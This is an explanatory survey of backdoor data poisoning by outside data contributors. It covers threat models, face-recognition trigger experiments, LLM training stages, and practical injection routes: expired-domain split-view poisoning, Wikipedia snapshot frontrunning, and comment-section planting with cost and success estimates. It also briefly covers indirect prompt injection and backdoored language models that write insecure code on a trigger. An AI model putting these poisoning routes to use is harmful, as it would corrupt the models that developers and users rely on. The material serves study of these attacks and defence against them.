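# Backdoors planted by a data contributor who cannot see the model: the threat model and its defences

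## Backdoors and training on pooled data

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that an attacker has chosen and that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its developer intended. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder in, for example with a secret password. A machine-learning backdoor needs no hidden code, because an attacker can plant one by adding examples to the model's training data. Developers now gather that data from so many people that adding to it often takes no special access.

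### Fitting a model to examples

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Take a face-recognition system that opens doors in an office building: a photograph goes in and a name comes out. Nobody writes rules for it about noses or jawlines. The developer collects photographs, attaches a label to each (the name of the person in it), and runs an algorithm that compares the model's answers with the labels and shifts the parameters a little, many times over, in whatever direction makes the errors smaller. With photographs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a model $f_\theta$ whose parameters are $\theta$, training searches for values of $\theta$ that make the average error

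$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

small. The loss, $\ell$, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label.

The formula has no term for an example's source, so a saboteur's photograph counts as much as one the developer took. The algorithm also fits wrong labels the same way it fits right ones.

Large models need far more training examples than developers can produce themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces the security problem to this demand. To build ever larger training sets, developers had to automate and outsource data collection, which removed trustworthy human supervision. The survey also points out that dataset creators often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas conventional computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep them out.

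OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, as well as OpenAI's own web crawler, private third-party datasets, and ChatGPT users' conversations, subject to their privacy settings. Outside vendors and experienced professionals wrote some of the material to order. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where the public can post code and data. A separate Anthropic privacy page also mentions crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay.

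All of these parties are contributors, and their pooled examples form an aggregated training set. Most contributors presumably mean no harm, but the developer cannot practically check every contributor or every example in a set this large.

### One pair of glasses

Suppose the door system covers 500 employees, and its developer has pooled 100,000 photographs from staff, contractors and a photo agency. One contributor adds 60 photographs of different people wearing the same model of glasses, and labels them all with the name of one senior employee, whose face opens most of the doors. The numbers are invented, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) carried out a very similar attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.

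Each of the 60 photographs is a poisoned example, meaning a training example that the attacker made or altered. The glasses are the trigger. The senior employee's name is the target label, the answer the attacker wants the model to give whenever the trigger is present. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here about 0.06%.

Training now has to fit the 60 poisoned photographs along with the 100,000 clean ones. The poisoned photographs show different faces, so the glasses, rather than any facial feature, account for their shared label. A change to the parameters that ties the glasses to the senior employee's name reduces the error on all 60 at once. The clean photographs still train the network to recognise people by their faces, and a large network has enough parameters to learn both. If there are too few poisoned photographs, the network may just memorise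 each one, and the glasses won't work for anyone else. With enough of them, the association carries over to faces outside the poisoned set, through the same ability to generalise that lets the system recognise an employee in a new photograph. The attacker can then get in by wearing the glasses.

This is dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong, and someone who knew the staff would notice if they looked at the right 60 photographs. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers clean-label poisoning more realistic when contributors can submit examples but someone else labels them, and says these attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

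### What an accuracy test measures

Before installing the system on the doors, the developer tests it on, say, 5,000 photographs not used in training. If the model identifies 4,900 of them correctly, its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 98%. A model trained without the poisoned photographs would score about the same, because the backdoor has almost no effect on the model's output for photographs without the glasses.

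The attacker also cares about the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the target label. If the model is shown 200 photographs of other people wearing the glasses and answers with the senior employee's name for 190 of them, the rate is 95%. Chen and colleagues write this as the probability $\Pr(f_\theta(x^b) = y^t)$, where $x^b$ is an input with the trigger and $y^t$ is the target label. They also measured the success rate with the wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, which the attacker wants to be zero. Otherwise the model has learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, and misidentifying a colleague who wears other glasses would expose the backdoor.

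Clean accuracy and attack success rate are measured on different photographs, so a model can score well on the first and still have a high attack success rate. If two of the 5,000 test photographs happened to show somebody in the attacker's glasses, the model would get both wrong, but its accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97.96%, too small a drop to prompt an investigation. To measure the attack success rate, the developer would have to know the trigger, which can be almost anything, such as an earring, a faint pattern across the whole image or, in text, a phrase or a style of writing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical tests of large language models can also miss a backdoor, because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

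A developer can instead try to keep the backdoor from forming, through sanitisation or robust training. Sanitisation finds and removes poisoned examples before the final training run. Robust training is designed so that any remaining poisoned examples have little effect. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes defences applied after training, which inspect or repair the finished model and usually rely on a small set of clean data.

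### Attacks that resemble backdoors

The earliest poisoning attacks simply aimed to make a model worse, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which the attackers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well. In the office building example, a contributor could do this by shuffling the names on thousands of photographs until the doors stop recognising people. Simple versions of the attack may require poisoning a large share of the training set, and the damage usually shows up in standard performance metrics. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, needs the model to perform well enough that the developer uses it.

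Targeted poisoning is closer to a backdoor. It changes the model's answer on only a few particular inputs, so clean accuracy barely changes. For example, an intruder might get the model to identify their own bare face as the senior employee. Because there is no trigger, the attacker has to choose these inputs before training, whereas a backdoor triggered by glasses can also be used by an accomplice chosen later.

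In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input until the trained model gets it wrong. In one of the best-known demonstrations, which also involves glasses, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or take them for somebody else. Chen and colleagues point out that those frames had to be made for each wearer, because they exploited errors the model already had. A backdoor attacker can use glasses from any shop, because the poisoned examples trained the model to respond to them. The attacker therefore has to act twice, once on the training data and once on the input to the trained model, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

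Language models add another source of confusion because they read outside text after training as well as during it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a web page or document that a deployed model will read. NIST attributes this weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The same web page could in principle be used for both prompt injection and data poisoning, but an injected instruction works only while the page is in front of the model, whereas a poisoned example works through the parameters and no longer needs the page after training. The term "backdoor attack" is not used consistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, applies it to some attacks that involve no training and instead place documents in a database the model consults when answering.

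### The stages of training a language model

The face-recognition system learned from a single labelled dataset. A large language model is trained in several rounds, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each may use a new dataset and a new loss function. Such a model's training data consists of several pools, each with different contributors.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every training stage, which few developers do. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous text collection from the ones before it. No one has to label anything because the next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the inputs and the labels. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion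 tokens, with Common Crawl making up 76.1% of the mix.

The next stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens that the developers selected to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Much of this material is synthetic, but 22.5% is filtered web pages from Common Crawl. Another 5.9% consists of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit threads, and 3% consists of questions from Wikipedia passages. Rewriting of this kind might well destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but the source text was still written by strangers. A shorter stage on long documents, many of them academic papers, completes the base model.

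Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, with one labelled as better. Developers can train the model on these pairs directly, as the Olmo team did, or use them to fit a separate reward model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a program that checks the result.

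| Stage | What the model learns from | Typical outside contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next tokens in a vast text collection | Anyone who publishes on the web |
| Midtraining | A smaller, selected collection | Web authors, after filtering or rewriting; makers of public datasets |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with example answers | Contractors, makers of public datasets |
| Preference training | Comparisons between answers | Crowd workers and other raters, users who leave feedback |
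| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | Authors of the requests; raters, by way of the reward model |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining from later stages because anybody can publish a web page, while attacking a later stage requires access to a part of the pipeline that ordinary web authors cannot reach. This is broadly right, but outsiders can still contribute to some later-stage data. Outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate them. Anthropic may also train on chats and coding sessions when users allow it, and it is easy to become a user. Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller than pretraining collections, so a given number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share.

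Researchers have planted backdoors through pretraining data, fine-tuning data and preference data. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a few poisoned preference comparisons can make the reward model score answers incorrectly whenever a trigger phrase is present, and reinforcement learning then passes the error on to the language model.

The terms from the glasses example also apply to language models, with one change. A language model has no fixed list of names to choose from, so the attacker has a target behaviour instead of a target label, such as writing insecure code or, in a model that works as an agent, taking a particular action on a computer. The attack success rate is the share of requests containing the trigger on which the model does it. The order of the training stages also creates a problem for the attacker that the door system did not, because a backdoor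 planted in pretraining, the easiest stage for a stranger to reach, has to survive every later round of training before anyone can use it.

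## What the attacker knows, controls and wants

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what counts as success. For a contributor who wants to plant a backdoor, the threat model amounts to a short game against the developer.

### The rules of the game

Let $D$ be the clean examples from honest contributors. The attacker has a budget $b$, the largest number of poisoned examples they can get into the training set, and chooses a trigger and a target label $y^t$. Write $\tau(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added. The game has four steps:

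1. The attacker submits a set $P$ of poisoned examples, with $|P| \le b$.
2. The developer pools the data into $D \cup P$ and may filter it, keeping a subset $S$.
3. The developer trains a model $f_\theta$ on $S$ by a procedure the attacker does not know.
4. Someone gives the finished model inputs that contain the trigger.

The attacker wins if two conditions hold:

$$\Pr\big(f_\theta(\tau(x)) = y^t\big) \ge a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{acc}(f_\theta) \ge \mathrm{acc}(f_0) - \delta$$

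Here $x$ is a random input whose true label is not $y^t$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is clean accuracy, $f_0$ is the model the developer would have trained on $D$ alone, and $a$ and $\delta$ are thresholds. In the door example the attacker has $b = 60$ and might want $a = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.5$ percentage points. Some attackers could settle for a much lower $a$. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, count any non-trivial success rate as a win, because a self-driving car that misbehaves occasionally can still do harm.

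*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls the first condition effectiveness and the second imperceptibility. The second name is a little misleading, because the condition concerns accuracy and an attack can meet it even with a trigger that anyone would notice.

The attacker has to commit to $P$ before the developer does anything. The developer can then inspect every example and label in the pooled set before choosing a filter and a training procedure. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, makes typical assumptions about the developer. The developer has full access to the data and full control of training, but does not know whether the set contains any poison, how much there is, the type of attack, the trigger or the target label. The developer also has a small set of examples known to be clean. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues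 (2024) consider even a small clean set impractical in some settings and design a defence that doesn't need one.

Few defences use the developer's chance to inspect the data before training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the finished model. Fewer than 5% work before training or combine several stages.

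Moving second is also of limited help to the developer, because the attacker wrote part of the data the developer inspects. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a similar game in which the attacker wants to cause errors in general. The developer removes examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. When the filter used the true centres, none of the attacks considered raised the error above 4% on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, even with 30% poisoned data. A real developer has to estimate the centres from the pooled data, so an attacker with the same share of poisoned data could distort the filter itself and push the error to 40%.

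Khaddaj and colleagues argue that inspection has a more basic limit, because nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about either the clean data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, without changing the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so the developer has no obvious reason to remove it.

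Their argument depends on the attacker's freedom to choose the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a different game, in which the attacker receives a random trigger after the original function is fixed. The game restricts the attacker this way because one who chose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A data contributor does choose the trigger, so a proof that the defender wins the random-trigger game does not apply to this attacker.

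### The 2017 face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues set out the contributor's threat model in 2017 and described its assumptions as the weakest in the poisoning literature. Their attacker does not know the model's architecture or parameters and sees no training data except the poisoned examples. The attacker can insert only a few examples, or a few tens, whereas most earlier work had allowed a large share of the training data, such as 20%. The trigger should also be hard for a person to notice. They mainly considered an insider on a data-collection team, but an outside contributor whose photographs and labels go straight into the pool is in much the same position.

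The experiments used about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. The frames were split into separate sets for training, making poisoned examples and testing, so the attacker never used a training image. The main model attacked was DeepID, a face-recognition network trained from scratch. An attack counted as successful only if the model identified the face as the target's with more than 85% confidence.

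In the first strategy, the trigger is a single photograph of a face. The attacker submits five slightly noisy copies of it, labelled with someone else's name. In all ten runs, the model gave that name to the photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for a model trained without poison. The test was fairly easy because every test image was a copy of the same photograph, so the result does not establish that a new picture of the same person would work.

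The second strategy, on which the glasses example is based, uses a pattern that can go on any face. With 57 poisoned images of faces in purple sunglasses, the success rate was around 90%, and clean accuracy again barely changed. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tried to make the trigger less conspicuous by using faint glasses in the training images and fully visible ones at test time. The medium-sized sunglasses still passed 90% with 57 images, but a large pair of black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. It took 577 images to get every pattern they tried above 90%. The paper's headline figure of about 50 examples therefore applies to a well-chosen trigger.

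The number of poisoned images the attacker needs also depends on the model, which the attacker does not know. Chen and colleagues repeated the sunglasses attack on VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. This network needed more poisoned images than the first, so an attacker who had planned for the first would have fallen short. The attack succeeded 86.3% of the time with 115 images and 93.1% of the time with 230.

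Real glasses were harder still. Five friends posed in real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the researchers tested each person on a model trained without images of that person's face. With the sunglasses, two of the five reached 100% with 40 poisoned images, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

Two details of the design make the attack look a little easier than it would be for a stranger. The poisoned images came from the same collection as the training images and were cropped and aligned the same way, so the attacker in effect knew what the clean data looked like. And although 57 images are less than 0.01% of the whole set, the average person had only about 470 frames. The poisoned images would make up about a tenth of those under an average target's name, which is much more noticeable to a developer who checks one person at a time. Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder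 check, removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but it removed none of the poisoned ones in either of the two attacks they tested.

### An attacker who runs the training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), which first appeared a few months before the face-recognition study, assumes a much stronger attacker. The victim lacks the computing power to train a network and either hires an outside firm to do it or downloads a ready-made model. The malicious trainer can add poisoned examples, change the learning algorithm's settings or set the parameters by hand. The victim specifies the architecture and accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on held-out data that the trainer has not seen. In one demonstration, a road-sign classifier classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than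 one percentage point.

A malicious trainer can measure the attack success rate before handing over the model, and start again if the rate is too low. A contributor submits once, without that feedback. The contributor's poisoned examples also sit in the developer's own dataset, where a filter might catch them, while the victim of a malicious trainer never sees the poisoned examples.

Gu and colleagues mostly planted their backdoors by adding mislabelled images containing a trigger to the training set, which a data contributor can also do. Later researchers have therefore used the method to model weaker attackers, and "BadNets" in a table of results often refers only to the kind of poison, regardless of who trained the model.

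### How much clean data the attacker sees

Even when the attacker cannot control training, published threat models differ widely in how much of the clean data the attacker can see or edit.

At the weak end, *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) assumes, as Chen and colleagues do, that the attacker knows nothing about the other training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, for simple models, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor even when the attacker knows none of the individual training examples. The proof does not address whether a filter would catch that example.

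A somewhat stronger attacker knows what the clean data is like. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can photograph the people in the dataset wearing the trigger. In the office example, this attacker might be a contractor who knows the staff, although a real contractor might have photographs of only one employee.

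Many attack papers go further and let the attacker read the entire clean set and edit part of it. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker may replace up to $B = \lfloor rN \rfloor$ of the $N$ examples, where $r$ is the poisoning rate. With 100,000 photographs and a rate of 1%, that is 1,000 replacements. Access to the whole set lets the attacker choose which examples to poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) select examples that are hard for a stand-in model to distinguish from the target class, because these look less out of place with the target label. They also test attackers who can poison only a particular subset of the data.

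For a pooled dataset, it is more natural to assume that the attacker adds examples than that they edit existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues allow only additions, because product reviews and user feedback arrive all the time, while changing somebody else's entry would require breaking into the system. Editing makes more sense when one party publishes or sells the whole collection. At the extreme, *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) gives the attacker full control of the data source. That assumption is far too strong for one contributor among thousands, but it is nearly right when a developer buys a complete dataset from a single supplier.

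Whether a generous assumption about the attacker's knowledge is a weakness depends on what the researchers want to prove. An attack is more worrying if it needs little knowledge, so a result that relies on the attacker reading the full clean dataset may overstate the danger from an ordinary contributor. A defence is more convincing if it holds against an attacker who knows everything. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker know both the clean data and the defence, on the grounds that secrecy is poor protection and a determined attacker can often work out the details.

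### What "black-box" means

Researchers often call the contributor a black-box attacker, but they define the term differently. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker does not know the architecture, and they list not knowing the training data as a separate assumption. Zhu and colleagues use it to cover both, but they also call their threat model similar to the one in *BadNets*, where the attacker controls the training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a black-box attacker, who poisons a small part of the data, with a white-box attacker, who builds the model and can poison all of the data.

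Abad and colleagues call an attacker "gray-box" if they inject examples but control neither the model nor the training. They reserve "black-box" for more indirect influence, such as putting stickers on real stop signs in the hope that someone will photograph them for a training set. The distinction is rather thin, because an attacker who uploaded a photograph of the same stickered sign would count as gray-box.

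*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses the term for an attacker who can only send inputs to a finished model and read the outputs. This attacker cannot use poisoning and instead exploits biases that the model already has.

| Work | Access to the training data | Sight of others' clean data | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Adds a few examples | None | Black-box |
| Zhu and colleagues | Adds examples | None | Black-box |
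| *Diversity Matters* | Replaces a share | All of it | Black-box |
| Abad and colleagues | Injects examples | Varies | Gray-box |
| *Everyone's a little bit racist* | None | None | Black-box |

The contributor is a black-box attacker, meaning one who does not know the model's architecture, training procedure or weights. Black-box attackers can still differ in how much clean data they see, so the success rates reported for two of them may not be comparable.

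### Is the threat realistic?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that no backdoor attacks on production models were publicly known, although practitioners regarded poisoned data as a credible threat. They expect the attacker's effort to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of poisoned data, since each extra batch may require new accounts and another pass through moderation. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* adds that a contributor has to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid alerting the developer, and that most research has assumed rates of 5% or less.

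Some published attacks poison a much larger share of the training set, but this can still be a small number of photographs. Wenger and colleagues had to poison 15–25% of their set, which an ordinary contributor to a large pool could never do. But their set covered only 10 people and held about 430 clean training photographs, so they needed roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones, which one person could easily supply. The face-recognition attacks on a set more than a thousand times larger used a similar number.

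A different objection is that a backdoor may not be worth the trouble. If the attacker has to alter the model's input anyway, an evasion attack could achieve the same result without any poisoned data. For example, the attacker could add an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as a patch but also requires tampering with the model. In their 2023 paper, they call backdoors with triggers covering 2–10% of an image "pointless", because patches of that size already fool unmodified models. Some patches work even when the attacker has no access to the model.

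This is a serious objection, because large triggers also require the fewest poisoned images. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a trigger covering 5% of each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, three poisoned images were enough to bring the success rate about halfway to its maximum. Smaller triggers required more. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) calls this trade-off the budget curve, which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a given success rate at a given poisoning rate. An attacker who can poison only a few images may therefore have to use a large trigger, the kind that a patch could replace.

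Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that the objection does not apply to small triggers. A backdoor trigger can be as small as a single pixel, while a patch that works on any image has to be large.

The trigger can also be something that turns up in inputs without the attacker's help. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a backdoor that made a model rate every film review containing a certain name as positive. Anyone who writes about that person supplies the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to modify any inputs. NIST describes backdoors as attacks that require control of both the training data and the input, and this one is an exception. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted it through tampered training code, but a contributor could aim for the same behaviour with mislabelled reviews. The trigger has to be fairly rare, or clean accuracy would suffer.

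Everyday objects are a compromise, since the attacker only has to wear or hold one. Wenger and colleagues tried seven, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, and six succeeded at least 98% of the time on one common network. Earrings succeeded only 69% of the time because the network relied mostly on the centre of the face. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks also become much less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from the training images. The poisoned photographs may be easy to obtain. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that public image collections already contain suitable objects alongside many different classes, so an attacker could relabel existing pictures.

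If a trigger occurs naturally, though, the attacker may not need to poison anything. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". But the training data has already fixed the label that a natural trigger produces, whereas a poisoner can choose both the trigger and the target label. Adding a tennis ball won't make the door system give the senior employee's name. Finding natural triggers also generally requires access to the training data or the trained model, which a contributor may not have.

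A backdoor can also be more private than an evasion attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone might exploit a model's natural weaknesses, but only people with a secret key can use the backdoors it describes. Those backdoors require a malicious trainer, and the paper does not guarantee the same privacy for a data contributor's backdoor. The closest evidence for a contributor comes from the 2017 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the wrong glasses never triggered the backdoor, though they tried only a limited number of pairs.

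## How a contributor's data reaches the training set

The budget $b$ counts only the poisoned examples that reach the training set. A contractor or data supplier can get examples into the set fairly directly, because the developer asked for them. A web author can only publish a page, which counts towards the budget if a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) visits while the poison is there and the developer's filters then keep the text.

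Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) first systematically studied how an outsider might do this. Their attacker has little money and no inside knowledge, but can read the lists of web addresses that dataset publishers release. They found two methods, one for datasets that consist of links and one for snapshots of sites that anyone can edit.

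### Images that change after indexing

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Publishers release lists because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original addresses, perhaps years after the list was published.

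Split-view poisoning exploits that delay. The list stays the same, but whoever controls an address can change the image there, so the developer may train on an image the publisher never saw. Owners often let domain names lapse, so an attacker can take over an address by registering its expired domain, without breaking into a website. The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list, and so controls the input but not the label.

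Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset, in 2023. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. They say $1,000 could buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets, although their table of 2023 figures gives a slightly lower range, 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for the English part of a LAION dataset from 2022. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

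The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing.)

They then tested whether an attacker who cannot change the captions can still do damage. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing images at addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, they tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. These results suggest that fixed captions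 do little to stop an attacker, but both attacks are targeted poisoning with no trigger, so they don't establish how many images a backdoor would need.

The proposed remedy is for the publisher to record a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloader then discards any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the publisher computed the hash before the attacker took over the address. It also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers could fool it.

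Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged. However, three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older face datasets had them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued guidance that warns of split-view poisoning through expired domains, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

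### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia page, but editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. If an attacker edits at a random time, a crawler will therefore usually copy the page either before the edit or after editors have undone it.

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on the live site, so developers train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia released twice a month. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot process reaches it. An editor may soon undo the change, but it stays in the snapshot permanently.

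Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the process went through the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. From these predictions and records of how long editors had taken to undo past changes, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles.

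That figure assumes the attacker edits every article once, so it is perhaps better read as the chance that a single edit gets through. At that rate, 250 poisoned articles would take nearly 4,000 edits, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would make that many edits difficult. The estimate is otherwise cautious, since it uses pessimistic assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. The researchers made no edits themselves because they considered a live test unethical.

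Many other language editions of Wikipedia appear to be easier targets. Of the 35 that the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. It could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from an attacker who cannot keep restoring the same edit. Or it could delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would reduce the vandalism by a factor of five. Both changes depend on an editor noticing the bad edit, so they would be less effective for rarely visited articles and small language editions,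 and would do little to stop changes that look valid to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report adoption only for the hashes.

Neither kind of remedy works for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a web page with and no community of editors checks the whole web. One idea is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

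### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only a tiny part of a modern text collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models. They chose comment sections as a route into the rest of the web, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. They also tracked the text through the developer's filters, which Carlini and colleagues had not done.

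Their estimate multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts comments}) \times P(\text{text is extracted}) \times P(\text{text survives curation})$$

Graf and colleagues first searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with short question-and-answer pairs, and ran a program that strips out menus and other clutter to leave plain text. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the Olmo team's filters, which check a page's form (such as its length and repetitiveness), language and quality. The table shows what would happen to a million pages if an attacker tried all of them.

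| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of pages, so the full calculation is

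$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the models it tested. To get 250 documents included at this rate, an attacker would need $250 / 0.0013$, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

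Most of these attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section. Only about 6,300 would end in a posted comment, which makes the attack sound easier. But the 3.4% includes pages that require an account to comment. Only about 23% of pages with comments accept posts without one, so an attacker who used only those would have to look through around 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

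Even that may be optimistic for the attacker. Spam filters and human moderators would delete some of the comments, but the estimate ignores this because a saved page doesn't show their effect. Graf and colleagues tested the posting step only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, using default settings that allow anonymous comments. The comments in this test had no trigger. They averaged 37.5 words, and 250 long pages with one such comment each may well teach a model less than 250 documents written largely as poison.

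Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, which suggests that pages mostly failed for reasons other than the planted text. When the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the comments based on the filters' results, the pass rate did not improve significantly. An attacker would therefore have to rely mostly on planting comments on many pages.

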